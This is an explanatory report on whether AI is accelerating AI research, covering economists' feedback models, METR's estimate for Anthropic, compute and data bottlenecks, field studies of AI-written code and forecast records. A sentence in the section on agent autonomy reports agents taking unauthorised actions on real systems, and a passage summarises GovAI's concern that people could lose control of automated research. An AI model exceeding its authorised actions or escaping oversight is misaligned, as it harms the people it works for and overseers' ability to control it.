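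They found almost no direct evidence on the second number, so they calculated how large it would have to be. The threshold is about 15% more research effort for each ECI point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to meet the threshold.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and his co-authors compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when experiments had not shown that AI sped up engineers. The newer model scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff later said that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and his co-authors think the return has been rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the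 step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

The 9% is probably too high as an average. It relies on staff's own estimates about Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. It also treats a gain in people's labour as a gain in all research effort, although compute matters too. But the 9% is an average over 16 points, and if nearly all of the gain came in the last few, the latest models could be above the threshold.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues take their figure for algorithmic efficiency from a 2024 estimate that it triples every year. They also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth, which also covers training after the first stage. With tenfold growth and the other inputs unchanged, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to around 7%, so the 9% would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration.

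Another method they describe suggests the opposite. It estimates the missing number by multiplying the share of a lab's research budget spent on running AI researchers by a factor of 0.15 to 0.3, which represents the importance of better models relative to more copies. To reach the threshold, that share would have to be at least half of the budget if the factor is 0.3, and slightly more than the whole budget if it is 0.15. In July OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, which implies that it was tiny at the start. No lab has published the share itself.

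In a July note for METR (2026), two of the economists call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The result is best read as showing which figures matter, and is only weak evidence about which side of the threshold the labs are on.

### What METR's November finding changes

METR's estimate came out after the economists' paper and is relevant to two of its inputs, including how fast algorithms are improving. METR is confident that training compute did not grow faster than before, so better methods, including better data, must account for the whole acceleration.

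The economists cite growth rates of about 4.5-fold a year for training compute and threefold for algorithmic efficiency, so algorithms provide about 42% of progress on a logarithmic scale. If total progress becomes 1.9 times as fast while compute grows at its old rate, algorithmic progress must be about three times as fast.

The other input is AI's effect on research. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which in this calculation means that AI makes algorithmic progress about 2.2 times as fast. Anthropic's best internal models are at least 16 ECI points better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so each point speeds up algorithmic progress by at most about 5% on average. If diminishing returns mean that doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the effort, the figure rises to 10%, which is still below 15%.

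So a doubled pace does not imply that the feedback can sustain itself. It would imply this only if nearly all of AI's help had arrived within the last five or six points of improvement, or about five months of progress at the public frontier. This is possible, since METR thinks AI's contribution grew during the year and that other causes mattered more at the start. In a passage thezvi quotes, METR sees a "significant risk" that further progress will bring even faster acceleration.

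Others doubt that AI caused so much of the acceleration. Naam cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, but leave open how much came from AI. If spending explains more of the acceleration than METR thinks, AI's effect per point is even smaller.

But spending can be part of a feedback loop too, because better models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, staff and data. Cunningham's team include this loop in a fuller version of their model, where it makes self-sustaining acceleration easier to reach. They expect it to work more slowly, and they note that labs still pay for most of their research with investors' money. While that is the case, the loop can continue only as long as investors expect it to.

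### Millions of AI researchers

Two weeks after the economists' paper, a group of prominent scientists signed a statement arguing that the feedback could become strong enough. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI (Stan, *The window for action may close*, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, signed in a personal capacity (InfoCom, *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»*, 2026).

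Only a few thousand people work on the most advanced AI models. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises the case that labs could add the equivalent of millions more by running copies of automated researchers in parallel. These would help build better successors, and years of progress could take months or less. GovAI expects governments to find this hard to manage, because dangerous capabilities could arrive before society adapts, people could lose control of the research, and a small lead could give one company or country decisive power. It wants inspectors inside the labs, mandatory reporting on automation, and the ability to limit how fast capabilities grow.

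According to GovAI's summary, preliminary evidence suggests the loop could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. InfoCom reports that the group also accepts that these obstacles, or a shortage of hardware, could prevent an explosion. The group therefore argues that governments should prepare for one, which is easier to defend than predicting that it will happen.

The effect of having a thousand times as many researchers would depend on whether labour can replace compute. The table shows three possibilities for a lab whose compute stays constant, assuming that labour and compute start in balance and have equal weight.

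| Relationship between labour and compute | Research effort with 10 times the labour | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| The lab needs them in fixed proportion | No change | No change |
| One can partly replace the other | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| One can fully replace the other | 5.5 times | About 500 times |

Some work also has to happen in sequence. For example, a thousand agents can't analyse a training run before it finishes. Phil Trammell, one of the nine economists, argues in a report listed in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) that limits on parallel work could delay a runaway acceleration even after AI has automated research.

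### Experiment compute

The best evidence that compute limits research is how much compute labs use for experiments. According to an estimate the economists cite, only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. A lab that already uses its chips this heavily can't test ten times as many ideas just because agents have written the code.

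Large training runs may also matter for finding and using better algorithms. Gundlach and his co-authors found that pretraining algorithms had improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. If the best new methods work only in very large runs, small experiments won't find all of them, and a lab that stops scaling will gain less from those it does find. Anthropic expects AI to design its own successor only "given enough compute".

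However, agents can get more work out of existing chips. Mint reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to schedule work that saved 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power, and that AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini by 1%. Those gains are small, but agents can also choose more informative experiments and stop bad ones early. Small-scale progress has sometimes been fast, too. The training time needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of roughly 2.5 each year. Labs may also have found methods that suit large runs because their runs were growing, and they might have looked for different methods if their computing budget had been fixed.

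Two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, had earlier used price changes to try to estimate how easily labour can replace compute, but their results were inconclusive. A lab could test this by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute. If doubling a team's agents added almost nothing while doubling its chips added a lot, compute would be the bottleneck. That trial would be expensive, so the economists suggest starting with a survey that asks managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

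### Judgement

In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert predicts that models will become central to AI development without causing runaway progress. He argues that adding agents and compute to a problem brings more repetition and wasted work, so progress will look closer to linear than exponential. His argument is supported by the tests in which agents did all the engineering for a research paper but chose weak claims to investigate. If people must still decide what is worth doing, their attention will limit how fast the whole lab can progress.

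AI might also improve only some parts of the process. If training a model requires two equally expensive computations and AI can optimise only one of them, it can at most halve the total cost. Some methods also have a limit. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham's group therefore expects spurts in which progress speeds up until AI has exhausted the possible gains in the parts it is good at.

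The strongest reply is that labs may not need good judgement if they can run many attempts. Agents that try hundreds of ideas and keep the best have already beaten researchers' proposals on problems with a clear score. People also may not keep their advantage in choosing ideas. In a large study by Si and others that the economists cite, reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with ideas from human experts. But an idea that reads well may fail when someone tries it, and another study they cite found AI weak at both choosing ideas and carrying them out.

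In a fair test, a lab would give the same compute to ideas chosen by agents and ideas chosen by its researchers, without telling the people running the experiments which were which. The lab would then count how many of each improved a full-scale model. If the agents' choices did as well as the researchers', judgement would no longer be a bottleneck for that kind of work. Labs could also report what share of the methods in each new model came from AI.

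If AI's judgement stays poor outside tasks with a clear score, progress could accelerate only in some fields. The economists consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. Models might quickly get better at programming, mathematics and improving AI training, while work that is harder to check changes much more slowly. The feedback loop depends only on the abilities that improve AI research, so slow progress in the wider economy would not be evidence that the loop had failed.

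### Data

The researcher Beren Millidge argues that much of the progress credited to better algorithms may come from better data. Cunningham and his co-authors count this argument among the best evidence against an acceleration. Removing bad text from the training data brings a large gain, but only once. After that, labs need new material, and some of it comes only from people with rare expertise or from slow events in the physical world, such as clinical trials, which an agent can't speed up even if it works a thousand times as fast.

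However, models increasingly learn from tasks instead of text, and AI can help build those tasks. A model can practice on a programming task with automatic tests for as many attempts as the lab can pay for. A 2024 study led by Anson Ho found that most algorithmic progress lets labs get more out of each piece of data. If so, better methods would relieve a data shortage. But there is some reason to doubt how much AI can help build training tasks, since OpenAI's records show that building training environments was among the tasks its agents failed most often.

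To test whether AI can replace human experts in building training tasks, researchers could compare models trained on AI-built tasks with models trained on the same number of expert-built tasks. If both improved equally on unfamiliar work, labs could expand AI-built training data as fast as their compute allowed. If the models trained on AI-built tasks improved only on similar tasks, human expertise would still limit progress. Labs' spending on outside experts is a cruder sign, but it should fall even as training grows if AI can replace them.

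### Power and chips

A software-only acceleration would not need new chips, but labs have never had to rely on software alone. The training compute of leading models has grown by a factor of four to five a year since 2010, while the world's stock of AI chips has recently grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Training runs can't grow faster than the chip supply forever. If training compute slowed to the growth rate of the chip supply, models would gain about 2 fewer ECI points a year than the roughly 17 that the economists' figures imply. Algorithmic progress would have to speed up by about 28% to make up the difference.

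Local opposition and the cost of chips could slow it further. Opponents forced the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Basil Halperin, another of the nine economists, argues that the economy may not grow fast enough to pay for ever larger investments.

But the supply of chips more than triples every year, which is not a shortage in any ordinary sense. METR tentatively found no sign that a lack of compute would block progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. A lab with rapidly growing revenue can also buy a larger share of the world's chips, which would let it speed up its progress even if the total supply grew at a steady rate. Labs can't all increase their share at once, so evidence from one fast-growing company may overstate what the whole industry can do.

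A slowdown in chip supply would be the best test of how much software improvements alone can advance AI. If the growth of a lab's compute fell by half and its models kept improving at the same pace, better methods would be compensating for the slower compute growth. If the models' improvement slowed in proportion, the lab's apparent gains from AI would have depended on hardware. Outsiders could run this test only if labs published the compute used to develop each model, and little such data exists for models released since 2024.

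## Agents and AI-written code outside the labs

AI labs are unusual workplaces because their staff get the newest models first, know the tools well and don't pay for them. Independent researchers have studied how AI changes programming elsewhere, in some cases by following the same programmers for more than two years. They found that programmers write far more code with AI but release only somewhat more software, and that new apps get no more use in total than before.

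### Companies that use agents

McKinsey's yearly survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), covered 1,719 people in May and June. At companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% of respondents said their company was scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies the share stayed at 22%.

If the 595 respondents from large companies were a random sample, the 40% would have a margin of error of about four points, so the rise is probably real. But "scaling" only means that a company has gone beyond experiments and pilots, so a bank that uses agents in one department counts the same as one that uses them everywhere.

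The effect on profits has not grown in the same way. In both years, about 37% of respondents credited AI with some of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax. A yes-or-no question can miss growth, because a company whose gain from AI rose from 1% to 4% of earnings would answer "yes" both times. But the share who reported both "significant" value and a gain of at least 5% also stayed at about 6%. Of the respondents who use AI at work, 80% said it made them more productive. Such impressions can be unreliable, as METR's first trial showed, and even a real gain for one employee may not raise the company's profits.

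### How long agents work alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses Claude Code records to show how much independence people give an agent. It measures turns, which start when Claude begins working and end when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed in late 2025, but the longest turns grew much longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, then fell somewhat as many new users arrived.

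The short turns don't conflict with METR's horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, the best Claude model at the time, because METR measures how long tasks take humans. The long turns grew smoothly across model releases. Anthropic concludes that people could already have delegated more than they did.

New users let Claude act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people with 750 sessions of experience. Yet the experienced users interrupted 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. Some of the difference may arise because people who distrust the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions. In 2026 agents also took unauthorised actions on real systems.

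Nearly half of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's interface for outside developers were in software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few percent. So programming is the best place to look for large effects outside the labs.

### Lab revenue as a sign of use

Todd calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Companies that pay more for AI are probably getting something useful from it, and competition from free models tends to keep the price below what the work is worth to them. Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, which is 81-fold growth at an annualised rate. Todd doubts this can last, because there isn't enough computing power to serve so many customers.

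Revenue is still an indirect measure, because it combines the number of customers, how much each one uses and the price. At one software company, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer, while the number of code changes per developer rose only 1.7-fold. Rapid revenue growth is therefore good evidence that people use AI much more, but weak evidence of how much more they get done.

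### A company told to double its output

AI writes a large share of code outside the labs too. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to the work of 170,000 developers. They estimated AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States. As with the labs' figures, this share does not measure how much more work gets done.

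The company with the twentyfold rise in spending provides better evidence. In June 2025 its chief technology officer gave engineers twelve months to double the number of pull requests each completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, slightly more than double.

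Some of that rise may have had nothing to do with AI. To separate AI's effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among co-workers whose AI use had not changed. By their main estimate, AI had made developers 1.46 times as productive by April 2026, measured in pull requests. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Two stricter methods put the average gain since adoption at only 14% and 18%, and neither result was clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think those methods are too strict because they attribute a gain that grows with use to the passage of time.

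The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The larger pull requests didn't necessarily achieve more, since agents tend to write longer code than people do. The number of new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total number of pull requests, so the work didn't shift towards routine changes either.

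The gain was about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached 100% only after nine months. It may have grown because developers learned to use the tools or because the tools improved. The study can't separate the two explanations, because everyone got better models at about the same time.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found evidence that the models mattered more. Among people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release, the gain fell, levelled off for months, then rose sharply when Claude Opus 4.5 came out. The gain from an older tool, whose model did not change during the study, did not grow. If this is right, better models have made a practical difference to programmers who already knew how to use agents.

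AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. This fits METR's early 2025 trial, in which AI slowed people down on large, long-established projects. The company had many new projects and no limit on AI tool spending, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

### Code that nobody reads

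The company's total number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Because the total had tripled, roughly nine times as many pull requests went without human review. The share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%.

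Code quality did not visibly collapse, as developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before or make unusually many bug fixes after AI-written changes. But these checks cover only a short period, so they would miss code that works today but becomes hard to repair in two years.

Human review has also declined in some open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. The gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, so a small number of very active people probably account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early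 2024, before coding agents, to below 30%. Their rate was already low before coding agents, so AI explains only part of the difference between them and other contributors.

### From code to software that people use

A pull request is still several steps from a product. Demirer and colleagues tracked the later steps with data on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. They compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because many current developers who seem not to use AI may use it privately.

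The researchers studied three kinds of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work alone on an assigned job. The table shows the combined effect of all three.

| Measure | Compared with before adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
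| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

These totals combine gains from different people, since the autocomplete data come from 2022 and the agent data from 2025, so no group of developers went from one line to 17. People may also adopt a new tool when they are about to be busy. Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular programming tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Busy periods could therefore explain some of the gain, but not most of it.

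The figure for releases is less certain than the others because most developers seldom release anything and had to be left out. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code but barely rose among those who adopted OpenAI's Codex.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a chain of stages. Each stage combines what comes from the stage before with human effort, such as checking the code or deciding what to ship. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A*, and people put the same effort into the next stage as before. With the values that best fit the autocomplete data, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

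(0.75 × *A*^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.3. The formula predicts that this would multiply files by 1.55 and, after four more steps, releases by 1.09, close to the measured 1.10. Even unlimited code would multiply files by only 1.59 and releases by about 1.09, because extra code can hardly replace the human effort at later stages.

The formula is a simplification fitted to a few numbers, but it explains why a tool that helps with later stages can be more useful than one that writes code faster. Agents increased the number of files, commits and pull requests by more than the formula predicts from their lines of code, presumably because they also helped with those stages directly. As agents take over more of the stages, the gap between code and releases could narrow.

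The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000–50,000 in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser more than doubled, and a long decline in new Android apps ended. But in all three stores, total use of each month's new apps or extensions in their first three months stayed flat or fell. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%.

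Many of the extra apps may be poor. Good ones may also go unnoticed, since people's attention does not grow with the number of apps. App stores also leave out the software that companies build for themselves. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one product or feature because it could build the same thing with coding agents. Tinkoff and colleagues did not measure how well those replacements work, but they could be useful even if no one downloads them from an app store.

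### Whether coding is solved

In *Coding is NOT solved*, Ewerlöf (2026), a software engineer who builds products with AI, disputes the claim by some people in the industry that coding is now "solved". He argues that the claim confuses writing code with running it, and that most of the cost of serious software comes after the code is written, from keeping it reliable, secure and up to date. He adds that someone has to answer for failures in hospitals, banks or aircraft, and nobody can answer for a system they don't understand. He accepts that people don't need to read the code of personal tools, prototypes and throwaway scripts, where mistakes do little harm.

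*Nobody here writes code by hand any more* (Sapunov, 2026) describes the opposite experience at Intento, Sapunov's translation company. Six months before it was written, people there still wrote a large part of the code by hand, probably most of it. During 2025, models failed at even small repairs to the company's ten-year-old platform. Sapunov first blamed the age of the code, but later decided the problem was that much of the necessary knowledge existed only in his colleagues' heads. If he is right, companies can increase the small gains on old code by writing that knowledge down, though this takes time.

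The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. When Sapunov turned an experimental translation tool into a service for customers, the monitoring, security and error handling, which Ewerlöf says people forget, took more code than everything else. Sapunov had AI write the code, but he still relied on detailed specifications, tests and records of design decisions to make sure it was right.

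Sapunov's most striking success was a browser game that he and his son made in about two evenings in March 2026. Claude wrote all 15,000 lines while Sapunov played the game and told it what was wrong. This proves that a model can do such a job at least once, but it doesn't show how hard the code will be to maintain or how often similar attempts fail, since people seldom write about their failures. The game also suited an agent unusually well, because it was new, a player could see most faults within minutes, and the rest would harm nobody.

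### What slow effects say about the labs

Progress inside the labs may be fast even though effects in the wider economy are weak. Labs can benefit from an app before customers discover it. Much of their work has a score that an agent can improve. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so most of its code is the newer kind, on which AI helped developers most in the study by He and colleagues.

Timing explains much of the apparent conflict. The GitHub study covers people who adopted agents in 2025, and the study of the company ends in April 2026, soon after Claude Opus 4.6 came out. In February, Anthropic's researchers said that Opus 4.6 made them about twice as productive, according to Todd. Outside the labs, the main estimate was 1.46 times as many pull requests on average, and about twice as many after nine months of use. Pull requests and self-reported productivity are different measures, but they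 roughly agree for models of the same period. The claims of four and then twelve times concern later models that no field study has covered.

The outside evidence counts against treating the amount of code as a measure of progress. The 2.3-fold gain calculated from the growth in Anthropic's code depends on the assumption that extra code can partly replace other work, which the best outside data contradict. If code has the same 40% weight but can replace other work as little as in the GitHub data, the gain is only about 1.2-fold. That is probably too low for a lab, because its researchers can move their own effort to the later stages and agents now help there too.

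The same data are a reason to doubt that the staff's twelvefold estimate holds for whole jobs. The company that He and colleagues studied had willing managers, unlimited tools and a public target, yet its developers needed nine months to double one count of their work. A similar study with the models of late 2026 would be a much better test. If a company with free access to those models only doubled its output, it would be hard to believe that similar tools make a lab's researchers twelve times as productive.

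## Forecasts compared with what happened

Several groups have collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores, task lengths and revenue. Some of these can now be compared with results to check whether AI is advancing faster than expected. Experts on a broad panel underestimated progress on benchmarks. People who follow AI closely were nearly right about benchmarks in 2025 but badly underestimated revenue. The best-known fast scenario predicted faster progress than occurred until November 2026, when its authors concluded from METR's estimate that Anthropic was ahead of the scenario.

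### What a missed forecast can show

A single wrong forecast is weak evidence that a forecaster misjudged the pace of progress. A forecaster's median is the value that the result is equally likely to land above or below, so about half of results should land above it even if the forecaster is very good. If results keep landing above the median, the forecaster is probably underestimating the pace. If the medians were well judged, ten independent results would all land above them only about once in a thousand times.

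But AI results are not independent. One new training method can raise scores in programming, mathematics and computer use in the same year, so five forecasts that miss in the same direction may have a single cause. Misses by different people in different years are better evidence.

A small error in forecasting the pace of progress can also produce a large error in the predicted benchmark score. On the ECI's logistic curve with a slope of 4, a model one unit below a benchmark's difficulty scores 2%. If the best model starts there and a forecaster expects it to be surpassed by one unit in a year, the forecaster will predict a top score of 50%. If the gain is 1.25 units, the top score will be 73%. The forecaster will have underestimated the pace by a fifth and the score by 23 percentage points.

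The choice of questions matters too. Organisers have little reason to ask about a saturated benchmark, so they pick ones where scores still have room to rise. The answer is usually the best score by any model, which can't fall. For long-range forecasts, definitions can matter more than the pace of progress. Two people may expect the same models next year and still give dates decades apart for "AGI", because one defines it by a much harder test.

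### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people whose earlier forecasts were unusually accurate. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. Wide disagreement among the experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts.

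The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon. The panel made these forecasts between 20 April and 11 May 2026, and the horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened.

| Group | Median for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Median year for an 80% horizon of eight hours |
|---|---|---|
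| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

Three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That was above the public's forecast for the end of the year and close to the other two forecasts. Naam later gave the same model's horizon as four hours, which would be above all three.

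The dates for eight-hour tasks look too late. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year requires a doubling about every seven months. Eight hours is then only 1.2 doublings away, but the experts' median forecast puts it three to four years later. These two medians imply that growth would suddenly become at least four times slower. They come from separate questions, so individual experts may have been more consistent. Still, at a doubling time of four months, a model would reach eight hours less than six months after Mythos. Naam's rule of thumb already gives about nine hours for the newest models, although that is an extrapolation. Both figures apply to METR's tidy tasks.

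Under the panel's demanding definition of AGI, a commercial system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median forecast for the year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

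The experts' forecasts therefore imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which is the 80% chance that it happens at all multiplied by the 50% chance that it happens by 2050 if it does. By the same method, the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. The question also asks when panelists will agree, which could be later than when the system appears. Such questions are easy to misread. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe an error in how the institute first presented a question about other panelists' views, which it then corrected.

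The institute's summary compares how much each group expects AI to matter by 2040, though it gives no AGI year for the public. It uses a scale by the forecaster Nate Silver on which level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered twice, the average forecast rose over nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.

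### Benchmark forecasts that were too low

Late in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% after the survey closed. That was about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

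The evidence for this miss is limited because the test had only 15 problems, according to a comment on the post. GPT-5.2 solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added two that no model had solved. But luck probably doesn't explain the whole miss, because a model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 only about one time in twenty.

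In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that both experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on three older benchmarks, MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY. Repeated underestimates on different tests suggest that these forecasters misjudged the pace of progress, at least on tasks with clear answers.

People who follow AI closely did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, recruited mostly through social media and an AI newsletter. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people.

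| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

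Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, and one was too high. Only the Cybench forecast was much too low, partly because some forecasters thought labs would hesitate to report high hacking scores. These results don't suggest that AI progress in 2025 was much faster than close observers expected.

They also can't settle the dispute about the longer term. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast no more accurately than those who expected them later. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think human-level machines are far off, because they doubt that the scores are much evidence of whether AI can replace people.

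### The record of AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called AI 2027 in April 2025. In it, coding agents speed up AI research so much during 2027 that superintelligence arrives by early 2028. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-writer suggested treating it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning the team thought progress would probably be slower.

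AI progress was at first slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, so ten months of the scenario would take just over 15 months. The best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with a predicted 85%. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted. But its annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

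The grade depends on how the authors combined their predictions. They averaged by category because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. A simple average of all 15 would have given 75%. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 66% of the pace shown in the authors' first published graph, which contained an error, but at 104% of the pace their model implied.

The largest shortfall was in how much AI sped up research. According to Second Thoughts, the speedup was only 17% of what the authors had predicted for that point, and the 65% grade mainly reflected benchmarks and data centres. The authors say much of the shortfall arose because they overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025. METR's first trial, in which AI slowed experienced programmers down, is some evidence that they did overestimate it.

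In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the grade to between 70% and 90%. The authors had removed expired predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had come in low, so the higher grade doesn't prove that events had sped up. They considered their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest error, because the poll they had chosen showed no rise. In the scenario, China also merged its AI projects by mid-2026, but they saw no sign of this.

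### Dates that moved later, then earlier

The group's own forecasts moved later in 2025 and then earlier in 2026. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. He counts coding as automated when a lab would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

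In August he estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without AI. He expected that gain to double every five months, and thought a lab would reach his milestone when coding was 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028. Forecasts based on revenue and on time horizons gave him similar dates. This agreement gave him some confidence, though the authors concede that their existing views may have influenced the numbers they chose.

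Three months later, estimates in METR's report on Anthropic implied that AI was making the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast, a larger speedup than forecast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this is five months ahead of AI 2027. In August, even under Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%.

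Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had also expected less, forecasting a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, according to thezvi. METR's central estimate implies that AI adds 70% to the pace, more than twice the 30% at the top of his range.

However, METR's estimate is too uncertain to show whether AI has sped up progress more than forecast. At the low end of METR's range, AI's factor is about 1.2, as Greenblatt expected. The AI 2027 scenario had AI making software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. With the economists' figures for how much of progress comes from better algorithms, METR's central estimate corresponds to about 2.2 and its low end to about 1.5, so Anthropic could be ahead of the scenario or behind it. METR studied only Anthropic, and Google and OpenAI have published no sign of a similar acceleration.

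### The forecasts for 2027

Lifland and colleagues now all think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. A lab with such AI would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Lifland's median forecast had been about 2030. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

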